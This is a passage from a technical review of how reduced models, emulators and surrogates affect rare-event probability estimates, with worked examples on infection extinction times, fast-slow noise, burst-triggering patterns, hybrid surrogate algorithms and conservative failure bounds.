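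Shared causes complicate the indices further, because correlated inputs explain some of the same variance. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, use a rule from game theory to divide the variance among the inputs. They add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and give each input its average contribution. The shares are never negative and sum to one. But Monteiro and colleagues point out that an input with no effect on the output can still receive a positive share. This can happen when it is correlated with an input that does have an effect. An ablation test would show that the model can do without the input that has no effect.

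All these measures depend on the assumed distributions of the inputs. Merritt and colleagues varied the means and variances of five normally distributed inputs by 10 percent and found that the relative uncertainty in the tail probability grew as the threshold rose. A mechanism that seems unimportant under one set of distributions may matter under another, so analysts should repeat the test with wider input ranges before dropping the mechanism.

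### Reductions tuned to typical outputs

Researchers in physics and biology have a more automatic way to simplify large models. They call a model "sloppy" if its outputs depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the others. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) reviews this work, including a reduction method that Transtrum and Qiu (2014) introduced in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries*.

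The modeller first chooses which outputs the reduced model must reproduce, then finds the combination of parameters that affects those outputs least and varies it until some parameters approach zero or infinity. The modeller writes the equations for that limit, which have one fewer parameter, and repeats the process until any further cut would noticeably change the chosen outputs. The set of all outputs the model can produce is called its manifold, and these limits form the manifold's boundaries. According to *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a case study of power systems, each limit corresponds to a physically interpretable approximation.

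*Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (Transtrum and Qiu, 2015) simplifies a model of an enzyme that binds to a molecule and converts it into a product. Measuring the amount of product over time reveals little about the separate rates of binding and unbinding. The method sends both rates to infinity while keeping their ratio fixed, which gives the Michaelis–Menten equation that biochemists had derived by hand. This approximation requires binding and unbinding to be much faster than conversion. If the extreme outcomes come from settings where conversion is just as fast, the reduced model will be wrong for them.

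They also applied the method to a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to two growth signals. The number of parameters they had to keep depended on what the reduced model was for:

| Outputs to reproduce | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| All the proteins in the model | 18 |
| Only the proteins measured in the original experiments | 12 |
| Only the last protein in the chain, for both signals | 6 |
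| Only the last protein in the chain, for one signal | 4 |

None of these models is the correct reduction for every purpose. The four-parameter model omits the other signal, so it can't be used to find out when that signal produces an extreme response.

Petrie and colleagues show how a reduced model can fail outside the conditions it was made for. They simulated an epidemic and fitted a standard model with an infection rate and a recovery rate. Early in the epidemic, few people have recovered, so the reduction method drops recovery. Late in the epidemic, most infections have already happened, so the method treats infection as instantaneous and keeps only recovery. Each reduced model fits its own period but fails in the time between the two periods.

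The model without recovery would be useless for estimating the risk that more than half the population is ill at once, because it predicts that everyone ends up ill at the same time. In the two-rate model, which includes recovery, the number of people ill peaks at about 15 percent of the population if each early case infects two others. The early data barely distinguish the two models, because both can produce the same exponential growth.

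Transtrum and Qiu's method aims to preserve the full range of the chosen outputs, not just one run, so it can work for extremes. But if those outputs come from typical conditions, it may remove a parameter that matters only near the threshold. The modeller can guard against this by also requiring the reduced model to reproduce outputs from extreme and near-extreme runs.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a related solution for a model that must cover several kinds of behaviour. They reduce the detailed model separately for each kind, then find the simplest model that contains all the reduced versions. For the cell-signalling pathway, modelling a steady rise in the protein took three parameters and modelling repeated spikes took nine. The combined model had ten and also produced interrupted spikes, which neither smaller model could produce. All its mechanisms came from the original 15-parameter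 model, so the procedure can't supply a mechanism that the detailed model lacks.

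## When may random variation be simplified?

A modeller can simplify random variation, like any other mechanism, if doing so moves few cases across the threshold. Usually only simulation can show how many cases move. For a few models, though, mathematicians have solved both the detailed and the simplified versions, so the error from simplifying is known exactly. A simplified version can describe everyday fluctuations well and still be wrong about the rate of a rare event by a factor of billions.

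### An infection that dies out by chance

Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, calculate how long an infection survives in a population of N people before it dies out by chance. People who recover can catch the infection again at once. The number infected, n, changes by one person at a time, at these rates:

- up (a new infection): Λ · n · (1 − n/N)
- down (a recovery): n

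The unit of time is the average time a person takes to recover. Λ is the average number of people one infected person infects in that time when almost everyone else is healthy. If Λ is above 1, the number infected in a population of N people settles around N(1 − 1/Λ), where infections and recoveries balance. With 1,000 people and Λ = 2, it stays around 500 for a long time, with a standard deviation of about 22. Eventually, though, an unusually long run of recoveries takes it to zero, and it stays there.

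Let τ(n) be the average time to extinction starting from n infected people. The next event comes after an average wait of 1/(up + down), and it takes the number infected to either n + 1 or n − 1. Therefore

τ(n) = [1 + up · τ(n + 1) + down · τ(n − 1)] / (up + down)

with τ(0) = 0. Doering and colleagues solve this exactly. The solution is a sum of products of the ratio r = up/down, which here equals Λ(1 − n/N). To die out, the infection has to descend one person at a time against the odds, and each step multiplies the average waiting time by about r. For a large population, the extinction time is therefore a slowly varying factor times the exponential of the sum of ln r over all the steps. With N = 1,000 and Λ = 2, r falls from 2 when almost nobody is infected to 1 at 500 infected. Its logarithm averages 0.386 over the 500 steps, so the exponent is 193, or 0.1931N.

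Many scientists replace the individual steps with a smooth random drift, which is called the diffusion or Fokker–Planck approximation. They treat the infected share x = n/N as a continuous quantity and write the extinction time as a smooth function T(x). They then expand T one step up and one step down as a Taylor series and drop everything after the second derivative. This leaves a differential equation that is easy to solve:

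(up − down) · T′ + (up + down) · T″ / 2N = −1

The two rates are per member of the population. The equation keeps the average and variance of the changes in x and discards the rest. Its solution has the same form as the exact one, but each step contributes 2(r − 1)/(r + 1) to the exponent instead of ln r. These contributions are nearly equal when r is close to 1. At r = 1.1 they are 0.0952 and 0.0953, but at r = 2 they are 0.667 and 0.693, and at r = 3 they are 1 and 1.099. Each step contributes slightly too little, and over hundreds of steps these shortfalls add up in the exponent.

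The table gives both exponents and the factor by which the diffusion's exponential falls short of the exact one.

| Λ | Exact exponent | Diffusion exponent | Shortfall, N = 100 | Shortfall, N = 1,000 | Shortfall, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0044N | 0.0044N | 1.0002 | 1.002 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.0721N | 0.0716N | 1.05 | 1.7 | 170 |
| 2 | 0.1931N | 0.1891N | 1.5 | 59 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 3 | 0.4319N | 0.4091N | 9.8 | 8 billion | 10⁹⁹ |

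The slowly varying factors in front of the exponentials differ little. At N = 1,000 they reduce the shortfall from 59 to 56 for Λ = 2, and from 8 billion to 7 billion for Λ = 3. Doering and colleagues mention a shortfall of about 10 million at N = 1,000, which they read off a graph without saying which infection rate it belongs to. Their formulas give that shortfall at a Λ of about 2.7. The graph shows the logarithm of the extinction time, divided by N, and on that scale 10 million and 7 billion are only 0.007 apart.

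These errors carry over to tail probabilities. Over a period much shorter than the average extinction time, the probability that the infection dies out is roughly the period divided by that average. If the estimated average is 56 times too short, the estimated probability is therefore about 56 times too high. In absolute terms the error hardly matters in this example, because the exact average with 1,000 people and Λ = 2 is about 10⁸³ recovery times. With 100 people, the exact average is about 120 million recovery times, and the diffusion gives about 87 million.

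A larger population does not justify a smooth curve, even though each person is then a smaller share of the whole. The number of steps down to zero grows in proportion to N, and the error in each step doesn't shrink, because r depends on the share of people infected, not their number. The approximation works close to the epidemic threshold of Λ = 1, where r stays near 1 all the way down. This safe range narrows as the population grows. Doering and colleagues require the steady infected share to be below roughly N^(−1/3), which is about 10 percent for a population of 1,000 (Λ up to about 1.1) but only 1 percent for a million (Λ up to about 1.01).

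Earlier tests made the diffusion approximation look more accurate than it is. Grasman and collaborators applied it to a similar model of an animal population, and it agreed with their numerical calculations. Doering and colleagues point out that all those cases were near the threshold, and that far above it the approximation has similarly large errors for the same model.

Choosing a different drift and noise can repair the diffusion so that it gives the correct exponent. The repaired equation still can't give both the correct extinction time and the correct distribution of everyday fluctuations, but the remaining mismatch is in the slowly varying factor, so it is far smaller than the original error.

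A cruder simplification, a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 22, errs in the opposite direction. It describes the usual fluctuations for Λ = 2 well, but extending it to zero gives an exponent of 250 instead of 193, which overestimates how long the infection lasts by a factor of about 10²⁴. Simplifying the noise can therefore make a model either overstate or understate the risk.

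### Fast noise and rare transitions

In many systems, the randomness comes from variables that change much faster than the one of interest, as weather changes faster than climate. *Large Deviations in Fast-Slow Systems* (Bouchet, Grafke and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens when a modeller replaces the fast variables with their average effect plus random noise. In the paper, X is the slow variable, Y is the set of fast variables, and a small number α measures how much faster Y changes than X.

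The law of large numbers gives the average path of X. The central limit theorem describes ordinary fluctuations around that path, which are proportional in size to √α. Large deviation theory covers big departures, such as a jump from one stable state to another. These occur at a rate of roughly exp(−barrier/α), where the barrier measures how improbable even the most likely route is.

For X to jump, the fast variables have to push it the same way for a long time. The barrier therefore depends on how likely an unusual average push is, and a function H contains that information:

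H(θ) = mean · θ + variance · θ²/2 + (third cumulant) · θ³/6 + …

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The third measures its lopsidedness and the fourth the weight of its tails. Here they describe the push accumulated over a time that is long for Y and short for X. An equation for X with Gaussian noise keeps the first two cumulants, the mean and the variance, and sets the rest to zero. That is correct only if the accumulated push is Gaussian. Otherwise the equation omits infinitely many nonzero cumulants, so adding the third or fourth doesn't make it exact.

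Bouchet and colleagues work through an example in which the average of the squares of K fast variables pushes X upwards, while X decays at a constant rate. The strength of the push depends on X in a way that gives X two stable states, at about 0.56 and 2.46. The Gaussian version has the same two states, and X fluctuates around each of them by the same amount in both versions. The everyday behaviour of X would therefore not reveal that the Gaussian version leaves anything out.

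They report that the barrier between the states is nevertheless almost twice as high in the Gaussian version. Their formulas give these barriers, per fast variable:

| Jump | Correct barrier | Barrier with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.56 up to 2.46 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| From 2.46 down to 0.56 | 0.039 | 0.025 |

With two fast variables and α = 0.1, the Gaussian version makes upward jumps about 900 times too rare and downward jumps about 1.3 times too frequent. Both errors arise because the push is an average of squares, which can't be negative and has a long upper tail, so strong upward pushes are more common and very weak pushes less common than under Gaussian noise of the same variance.

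In a version with two slow variables, the Gaussian equation also predicts the wrong route between the stable states, so an analyst who used it to choose which warning signs to monitor would choose the wrong ones.

If the fast variables are Gaussian and act on X in proportion to their size, rather than through their squares, the terms the simplification omits are all zero. The Gaussian equation then gives the right barriers, even for jumps between stable states, as long as the fast variables are fast enough for the theory to apply.

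The averaged equation can also be a poor guide to where importance sampling should run the detailed model. Spiliopoulos (2012), in *Large Deviations and Importance Sampling for Systems of Slow-Fast Motion*, finds that sampling rules derived from the averaged equation are inefficient, and that an efficient rule must also account for the current state of the fast variables. The right rule also depends on whether the noise is small or large compared with the gap in speed between the fast and slow variables, or similar to it. A poor rule would still give an estimate that is correct on average, because the sampling weights compensate for it, but it could need far more runs than expected.

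### Quiet variables that set off bursts

Projection methods simplify variation by keeping a few dominant patterns and discarding the rest. The most common way to choose the patterns is proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), known in statistics as principal component analysis. It ranks patterns by how much of the variance they account for, which in a moving fluid usually means how much energy they carry. A pattern with little energy can still set off an extreme event, so POD may discard patterns that matter for estimating extremes.

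Farazmand and Sapsis (2016), in *Dynamical indicators for the prediction of bursting phenomena in high-dimensional systems*, built a small model that shows how a simplification can miss a burst. Two of its variables, x and y, spiral slowly from one resting point towards another. The third, z, shrinks towards zero near the first point but grows near the second. In their simulation, z stays almost at zero for about 900 time units and then bursts. A modeller who extracted the dominant patterns from the first 800 time units would keep x and y and drop z. Without z, the model spirals into the second resting point and stays there.

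In *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections*, Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues (2026) simulated a larger example, a network of 101 connected units that behave somewhat like nerve cells. Each unit has an activity variable and a recovery variable. Usually only some of the units fire together, but occasionally all of them do. The recovery variables are about ten times smaller than the activity variables, so POD almost ignores them.

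Zolman and colleagues instead calculated how much a small change in each variable would alter the network's energy over the next 100 time units, then ranked highest the patterns that both vary and have a large effect. Suppose one pattern has a standard deviation of 10 and changes the later output by 0.1 per unit, while another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and changes it by 100 per unit. The first has 10,000 times the variance, but a change of one standard deviation in the second moves the output ten times as much.

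The new ranking identified unit 23 as critical. The units tend to synchronise when its activity and recovery variables have the same sign, and they fall out of step when the signs are opposite. A classifier using only the two top-ranked patterns correctly identified 87 percent of the states that led to an event within 50 time units and 96 percent of those that did not. In the run shown, nudging the network along those two patterns whenever the classifier predicted an event prevented the event, which is stronger evidence of a cause than prediction alone.

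A reduced model can also lose a trigger without discarding a low-energy pattern. *A variational approach to probing extreme events in turbulent dynamical systems* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2017) studies the Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid driven by a wavy force. The flow occasionally dissipates energy in sudden bursts. Many patterns of motion exchange energy in it, so watching a simulation doesn't show which exchange matters for the bursts. Farazmand and Sapsis searched the states that the flow is likely to visit for those from which its energy intake grows fastest.

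The search identified three interacting waves. A burst is triggered when a large-scale wave suddenly loses its energy to the shorter wave that the external force drives. The flow then absorbs more energy from the force. It also dissipates more, because the shorter wave dissipates 16 times as much energy as the large-scale wave at the same amplitude. In their later review, *Extreme Events*, Farazmand and Sapsis (2018) use the strength of the large-scale wave as a warning sign. A burst is almost certain to follow shortly when the strength is below 0.3 and very unlikely when it is above 0.5, but the warning is useless more than about four time units ahead.

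POD captures large-scale motion in this flow but doesn't separate the dangerous states from the ordinary ones. When Zolman and colleagues plotted the flow using the two leading POD patterns, the bursts were scattered among the ordinary states. With their own two leading patterns, the ordinary states formed a ring and the bursts fell inside it. It took at least eight POD patterns to predict bursts as well as those two patterns did.

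Blonigan, Farazmand and Sapsis (2018) warn in *Are extreme dissipation events predictable in turbulent fluid flows?* that extracting the patterns from the extreme events themselves may not solve this problem, because the patterns that trigger an event may carry little energy even while it is happening. *A conditional space-time POD formalism for intermittent and rare events* (2018) partly addresses this by extracting patterns that extend over time, including the period leading up to each event. When applied to bursts of noise from a jet, the method recovered the disturbance from which a burst grows. But it still ranks patterns by energy, and it requires a collection of recorded events, which is hard to obtain for the rarest ones.

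### What to check before averaging noise away

A modeller who replaces discrete steps, such as infections or successive AI systems, with a smooth curve should check the odds of a step up against a step down along the whole path to the extreme outcome. Odds near 1 in the typical state are weak evidence that the curve is accurate, because every stable state has them. If the rates of steps up and down are both known, the modeller can calculate their ratio r at each step, add up ln r and 2(r − 1)/(r + 1) separately over all the steps, and subtract one total from the other. A difference of 0.1 means an error of about 10 percent in the estimated rate of the extreme outcome, and a difference of 5 means an error of a factor of about 150. For a model as simple as the infection model, Doering and colleagues recommend using the exact solution instead.

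When the rates are too complicated for that, the modeller can compare the two versions at several small sizes. In the infection model with Λ = 3, the diffusion's extinction time is too short by a factor of about 2.7 for 50 people, 8.5 for 100 and 83 for 200. A test at 50 people alone might have suggested a tolerable error, but each doubling of the population roughly squares it. A straight line through the logarithms of these factors, plotted against population size, would predict the seven-billion-fold error at 1,000 people without a run at that size.

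To test whether Gaussian noise can replace the fast variables, the modeller can hold the slow variable fixed, run only the fast part and record its average push on the slow variable over each of many short periods. If the distribution of these averages is lopsided, heavy-tailed or cut off at a hard limit, Gaussian noise will probably give the wrong rate for rare jumps. The modeller should repeat the test at several values of the slow variable between the typical state and the threshold, since the noise may vary with it. A histogram that looks Gaussian is only weak evidence that the replacement is safe, because rare jumps depend on the far tail, and a short record contains few samples from it.

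Before dropping low-variance patterns, the modeller can rank them by their effect on the extreme output, as Zolman and colleagues did. The ranking depends on how the output responds to small changes in the system's state. If the simulation can't calculate those responses, they show that a neural network trained to imitate the system can do so instead. But a network trained only on quiet periods may not learn what the quiet variables do, and would then give a low rank to the same patterns that POD discards.

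## How is a substitute validated, and how can a few detailed runs correct it?

Analysts usually validate a reduced model by comparing its predictions with detailed runs not used to build it. For a rare outcome, a convincing check can take more detailed runs than estimating the probability directly from detailed runs. A few detailed runs are more useful if the analyst chooses them close to the threshold, where the reduced model is most likely to misclassify an outcome, and uses the results to correct the estimate.

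### Ordinary checks on an emulator

Bastos and O'Hagan set out the usual checks in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (2009). The analyst holds back some detailed runs from the fitting, then uses the emulator to predict their outputs. Dividing each prediction error by the prediction's standard deviation gives a standardised error. If the standard deviations are right, about 95 percent of the standardised errors lie between −2 and 2. A coverage check counts the held-out outputs that fall inside the emulator's 95 percent intervals. If far fewer than 95 percent do, the intervals are too narrow.

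An emulator can pass all of these checks and still give the wrong tail probability, because random held-out runs, like random training runs, rarely include extreme outcomes. An overall score also can't show how accuracy differs between thresholds. The spacecraft surrogate built by Gaymann and colleagues was much less accurate at the rarer threshold, which had only one training run near it.

A small standardised error can also hide a misclassification. Suppose the river floods at about 8 metres, an emulator of the flood model predicts a depth of 7.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the detailed model gives 8.1. The standardised error is only 0.67, but the emulator has missed a flood. Overall coverage is also insensitive to errors in the extremes. If 1 outcome in 1,000 is extreme, the intervals could miss all of them and coverage would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

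Placing held-out runs near the threshold, and counting misses and false alarms separately, tests the emulator where errors are most likely to matter, but it doesn't rule out misses elsewhere. Suppose the tail probability is about 1 in 1,000, and the analyst wants to be 95 percent sure that the emulator misses no more than a tenth of it. That means at most 1 input in 10,000 can be a miss. Showing this takes about 30,000 random runs without a miss, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs only about 10,000 runs to produce ten extreme samples.

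### Correcting for structural error

Those checks compare an emulator with a detailed model, which may itself be wrong about the world. Kennedy and O'Hagan's calibration method allows for this by adding a discrepancy term. In its simplest form:

observation = model output at the best parameter values + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy depends on conditions such as the river's flow. The analyst represents it with a Gaussian process and estimates it jointly with the model's parameters from field data. Where observations are plentiful, the corrected predictions can be accurate even if the model lacks a mechanism.

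Far from the observations, the estimated discrepancy returns to whatever average the analyst assumed at the start, which is usually zero. Its error band widens there, but the final width also depends on the analyst's assumptions. Suppose, for example, that gauge readings exist only for flows of around 1,013 cubic metres per second. The flood formula with a friction coefficient of 30 gives a depth of 2.14 metres at that flow, and the gauge shows 2.36. At least three explanations fit:

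| Explanation | Depth at a flow of 1,013 | Depth at a flow of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The friction coefficient is really 25.5 | 2.36 m | 8.76 m |
| The formula is always 0.22 m too low | 2.36 m | 8.16 m |
| The formula is 0.22 m too low at ordinary flows and correct at high ones | 2.36 m | 7.94 m |

The first two imply a flood at the higher flow and the third doesn't. More readings at ordinary flows would not settle the question, and they would not show the effect of debris that jams under a bridge only when the flow passes 5,000.

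It is easier to learn how a reduced model differs from a detailed one than how either differs from reality, because an analyst can run the detailed model under extreme conditions but can't produce a thousand-year flood to test them against.

### Running the detailed model near the threshold

Li and Xiu, who constructed the accurate surrogates with wrong failure probabilities, also proposed a remedy. Their hybrid algorithm relies on the surrogate far from the threshold and on the detailed model close to it:

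1. Fit a surrogate to the detailed model's output, measured so that zero is exactly at the threshold.
2. Choose the half-width γ of a band around zero.
3. Draw a large number of random inputs and run the surrogate on all of them.
4. If the surrogate's output is outside the band, accept its classification. If it is inside, run the detailed model on that input and use the result instead.
5. Divide the number of extreme outcomes by the number of inputs.

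They prove how wide the band has to be. Let e be the surrogate's root-mean-square error, and let ε be the largest error in the tail probability that the analyst will accept, apart from sampling error. The algorithm meets this standard whenever

γ > e / √ε

Outside the band, the surrogate can misclassify an input only if its error there exceeds γ. Since the mean squared error is e², the error can exceed γ for at most a share e²/γ² of the inputs. Setting that share equal to ε gives the formula. Li and Xiu prove a more general version that uses the mean of the error's p-th power instead of the mean squared error.

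Suppose the detailed output has a standard normal distribution and the threshold is 3, so the tail probability is 0.00135. The analyst draws 100,000 inputs and accepts an error of 0.0001. If the surrogate's root-mean-square error is 0.01, the half-width has to be 1. About 2,270 of the inputs give outputs between 2 and 4, and the detailed model has to run on all of them. If the surrogate's error is 0.001, the half-width falls to 0.1 and the number of detailed runs to about 90.

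The theorem allows for the worst possible pattern of errors, so the band is often wider than necessary. If errors of typical size 0.01 followed the same normal distribution everywhere, a half-width of 0.04 would be enough, with about 35 detailed runs. But surrogates often have larger errors in the tail, which would make a band that narrow unsafe. The band has to be wider for rarer events because the acceptable error shrinks with the probability. For a tail probability of one in a million and an acceptable error of a tenth of that, γ has to be more than 3,000 times e.

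The theorem covers even the constant surrogate from Li and Xiu's counterexample. With that surrogate, every input falls inside the band, so the answer is right but the surrogate saves no detailed runs.

Analysts rarely know e, so Li and Xiu also give a version that doesn't require it. This version starts with the surrogate's estimate and sorts the inputs by how close the surrogate's outputs are to the threshold. It runs the detailed model on the closest 100, corrects their classifications, and moves to the next 100. It stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged.

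One of Li and Xiu's tests uses a quantity that grows or shrinks exponentially at a random rate, and a run fails if the quantity ends below half its starting value. A million detailed runs gave a failure probability of 0.00356. Li and Xiu then applied the batch method to the same million inputs, using polynomial surrogates of increasing order.

| Order of the polynomial | Detailed runs before stopping | Error, as a share of the correct probability |
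|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428,900 | 160% |
| 3 | 28,700 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 70% |
| 7 | 6,000 | 14% |
| 9 | 600 | 16% |
| 11 | 300 | 0 |
| 15 | 200 | 0 |

With the best surrogate, 200 detailed runs gave the same answer as a million, not counting the work of building the surrogate. A harder test used a model of a cell-signalling chain with six random inputs. In that test, 3,600 detailed runs gave a probability within 0.00001 of the 0.0405 obtained from a million runs.

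With the fifth-order polynomial, the stopping rule ended the runs too early. One batch left the estimate unchanged, so the method stopped after only 1,000 runs, although many misclassified inputs lay further from the surrogate's threshold. A batch can also leave the estimate unchanged if its misses and false alarms cancel. An analyst can reduce both risks by counting the disagreements in each batch and stopping only after several batches have none.

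### Using the surrogate to choose where to sample

Importance sampling can use a surrogate to choose inputs for the detailed model. The analyst draws inputs mostly from regions where the surrogate predicts extreme outcomes, then runs the detailed model on every input drawn. Each run that produces an extreme outcome gets a weight of p/q, where p is the input's probability density under the assumed distribution and q is its density under the new sampling scheme. The estimated probability of an extreme outcome is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

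Because the detailed model classifies every outcome, a poor surrogate makes the sampling less efficient without biasing the estimate. This holds only if q is above zero wherever the detailed model gives an extreme outcome. If the surrogate never predicts extremes in some region and the analyst never samples there, the estimate misses any extreme outcomes in that region.

For example, suppose the surrogate predicts extreme outcomes in a region that contains 0.2 percent of the inputs, and half of these really are extreme. Another 0.05 percent of the inputs are extreme but lie in a separate region that the surrogate treats as safe. The true tail probability is 0.15 percent. An analyst who makes 1,000 detailed runs in the first region alone will estimate the tail probability at about 0.10 percent, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. More runs there would reduce the standard error,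 but the estimate would remain a third too low.

The standard precaution is to draw some of the runs from the original distribution. Drawing a tenth of the 1,000 runs this way makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. But there is a 95 percent chance that none of these roughly 100 runs lands in the missed region, which leaves the estimate at about 0.0010. In the other 5 percent of cases, a run lands there and its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.011. An analyst who does the study once will therefore probably get an answer that is too low, with no sign that anything is wrong.

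*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) combines this precaution with a Gaussian process emulator. Its method samples inputs roughly in proportion to p times the emulator's probability that the output is extreme. Where there have been few runs, the emulator's error band is wide and that probability is well above zero, so the method samples there early. It also draws some runs from the original distribution. The share of these runs starts at 30 percent and falls slowly enough that the method eventually samples every region.

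One test of the method used a function of two inputs with four separate extreme regions. The first five runs missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. The estimate settled after about 100 runs for a tail probability of 0.002, and after about 200 for one of 0.00009. In another test, on a steel shaft under bending and twisting with five random inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 in a million, the method came close to the right answer in fewer than 100 runs.

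A guarantee that holds only eventually offers little protection in a study of a few hundred runs. If the exploratory share falls with the square root of the number of rounds, 100 rounds of five runs include only about 28 exploratory runs. The chance that any of these lands in a region containing 1 in 1,000 inputs is about 3 percent. To find such a region, the method would therefore depend on the emulator's error band being wide there.

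Renganathan and Booth estimate the tail probability from a very large number of surrogate runs, then use the detailed runs to correct that estimate for misses and false alarms. However, they correct the surrogate, a Gaussian process, with the same detailed runs they used to fit it. A Gaussian process matches its training runs exactly, so it has no misses or false alarms on those runs, and the correction in their formulas is always zero. The final estimate is therefore the same as the surrogate's uncorrected estimate, and their argument that it is unbiased fails. Their good test results probably reflect an accurate surrogate.

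New detailed runs would correct the surrogate's estimate. Suppose the surrogate gives a tail probability of 0.001, and the inputs near its threshold have a total probability of 0.002. The analyst runs the detailed model on 100 new random inputs from that group and finds three misses and one false alarm. The correction is 0.002 × (3 − 1)/100 = 0.00004, or 4 percent of the estimate, with a standard error of about the same size. A hundred runs are therefore enough to show that errors near the threshold change the estimate by no more than about 12 percent. They do not test for errors in a separate region far from the threshold.

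### Refining the surrogate near the threshold

Detailed runs near the threshold can also improve the surrogate. Li and Xiu's algorithm runs the detailed model on every input inside the band, of which there may be thousands. Gaymann and colleagues instead run it on a few chosen inputs there and fit a second polynomial that replaces the first inside the band.

They compared the two approaches on a function of two inputs with a failure probability of 0.0254. Out of ten million random inputs, about 23,000 fell inside the band. Their method used 40 runs for the first polynomial and 17 for the second. Over 100 repetitions, its estimates averaged 0.0255, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. When they limited Li and Xiu's method to 17 runs inside the band, its estimates averaged 0.0268, and the standard deviation was 14 times as large.

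The result depends on whether the band contains the true threshold. Gaymann and colleagues set its initial width from the first polynomial's largest error on its own training runs near the threshold. Such errors are usually smaller than the errors on new runs, so the band may be too narrow. On a function of one input, the first polynomial's estimate of the failure probability was off by 6.8 percent. Six more runs inside the band reduced the error only to 1.6 percent, because part of the region around the true threshold lay outside the band. With the band twice as wide, the same number of runs removed the error.

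Gao and Karniadakis alternate between refining the surrogate, a neural network, and moving the sampling distribution. In each round they draw candidate inputs from the current distribution, run the detailed model on a few that are near the estimated threshold and far from each other, and retrain the network on all the runs so far. They then use the network to shift the distribution further towards the extreme region. On their function with four failure regions, importance sampling that used the detailed function throughout came within 1 percent of the right answer with about 11,000 runs, while their method came within 3 percent with about 190. That figure divides 32 initial runs among 50 repetitions, so a single estimate would take about 220.

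Gao and Karniadakis built the sampling distribution from four components because they knew that this test had four failure regions. An analyst would rarely know the number in advance. Their final estimate relies on the network's classifications, so if the network misclassifies a region, the estimate is biased, and drawing more samples from the network doesn't remove the bias. Gaymann and colleagues' current method has a related limitation, since it assumes a single band around a single failure region.

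### Upper bounds on the probability of failure

Certifying a nuclear plant or an aircraft may require an upper bound on the probability of failure, not just a good estimate. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews ways to calculate one. Bousquet notes that most surrogate methods come with proofs that the estimate converges as the number of runs grows. Such a proof is little use to a certifier when the detailed model requires too much computation to run often.

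The firmest bounds require assumptions about the shape of the detailed model. One is that its output changes no faster than a known rate L as the inputs change, a property called Lipschitz continuity. The analyst scales each input to run from 0 to 1, divides the parameter space into cubes and runs the detailed model at the centre of each. In a cube with sides of 1/4, every input is within 1/8 of its value at the centre. If L is 8 metres per unit, the water level anywhere in the cube is within 1 metre of the level at the centre. The whole cube is therefore safe if the water level at its centre is 2 metres below the top of the dyke. The analyst splits undecided cubes into smaller ones and repeats. The upper bound on the probability of a flood is the total probability of the cubes not yet shown to be safe.

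The number of runs this requires grows quickly with the number of inputs. With d inputs and n runs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), and no algorithm can improve on that rate under the same general assumptions. Cutting the gap to a tenth takes ten times as many runs with two inputs, but 10,000 times as many with five. The analyst also has to know L, which is hard to establish for a complex model. L is easier to calculate for a neural network, but then the bound applies to the network's failure probability, not the detailed model's.

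A different assumption is that the model is monotonic, meaning that increasing a given input always moves the output in the same direction. In the flood formula, a higher flow and a rougher bed both raise the water. A flow of 4,000 on a bed with K = 15 gives a depth of 7.4 metres, which is not a flood. If the bed levels stay the same, this run also rules out a flood for every lower flow on a smoother bed, and a run that does flood shows that every higher flow on a rougher bed floods too.

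Monotonic bounds also loosen as inputs are added. Bousquet reports a test that used 200 runs to bound a true probability of 1 in 2,000. The gap between the bounds was about 4 to 6 percent of the true probability with two inputs and almost nine times the true probability with four.

Shifted surrogates avoid assumptions about the detailed model's shape. The analyst compares the surrogate with the detailed model on a set of test runs, then shifts all the surrogate's predictions towards failure until none of the test predictions is too optimistic. A theorem in Bousquet's review bounds the share of new inputs on which the shifted surrogate is still too optimistic. The bound is useful only if it is smaller than the tail probability. Lowering it to the tail probability takes about 512 test runs if that probability is 1 in 10, and about 8,280 if it is 1 in 100. The same formula gives about 111,000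 for 1 in 1,000, which is eleven times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo needs for ten extreme samples.

With fewer runs, the bound can be wrong. Bousquet tested shifted neural networks on a problem whose answer he knew, using only networks that scored at least 0.9 on a measure like R-squared. For a true probability of 0.001 and four inputs, the upper bound averaged 0.0062, about six times the true value. It still fell below the true value in 34 percent of the trials.

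A related method fits the surrogate and its shift together, requiring the surrogate's failure probability to be at least as high as that in the training data at every threshold in those data. The table compares results from Bousquet's review for all these approaches.

| Approach | Inputs | Detailed runs | True probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known maximum rate of change | 1 | 32 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 |
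| Monotonic model | 4 | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Monotonic model | 6 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Shifted neural network | 4 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.0062 on average, false in 34% of trials |
| Surrogate and shift fitted together | 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Bousquet concludes that certification with surrogates is still a hard problem. Few complex models are known to satisfy the assumptions behind the firm bounds, and shifted surrogates can give false bounds at a practical number of runs. Most published tests are also small, with failure probabilities well above those of severe industrial accidents. He suggests combining the two approaches by shifting a surrogate and then bounding its failure probability using its own geometry, which is easier to check than the detailed model's.

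### When no detailed run is affordable

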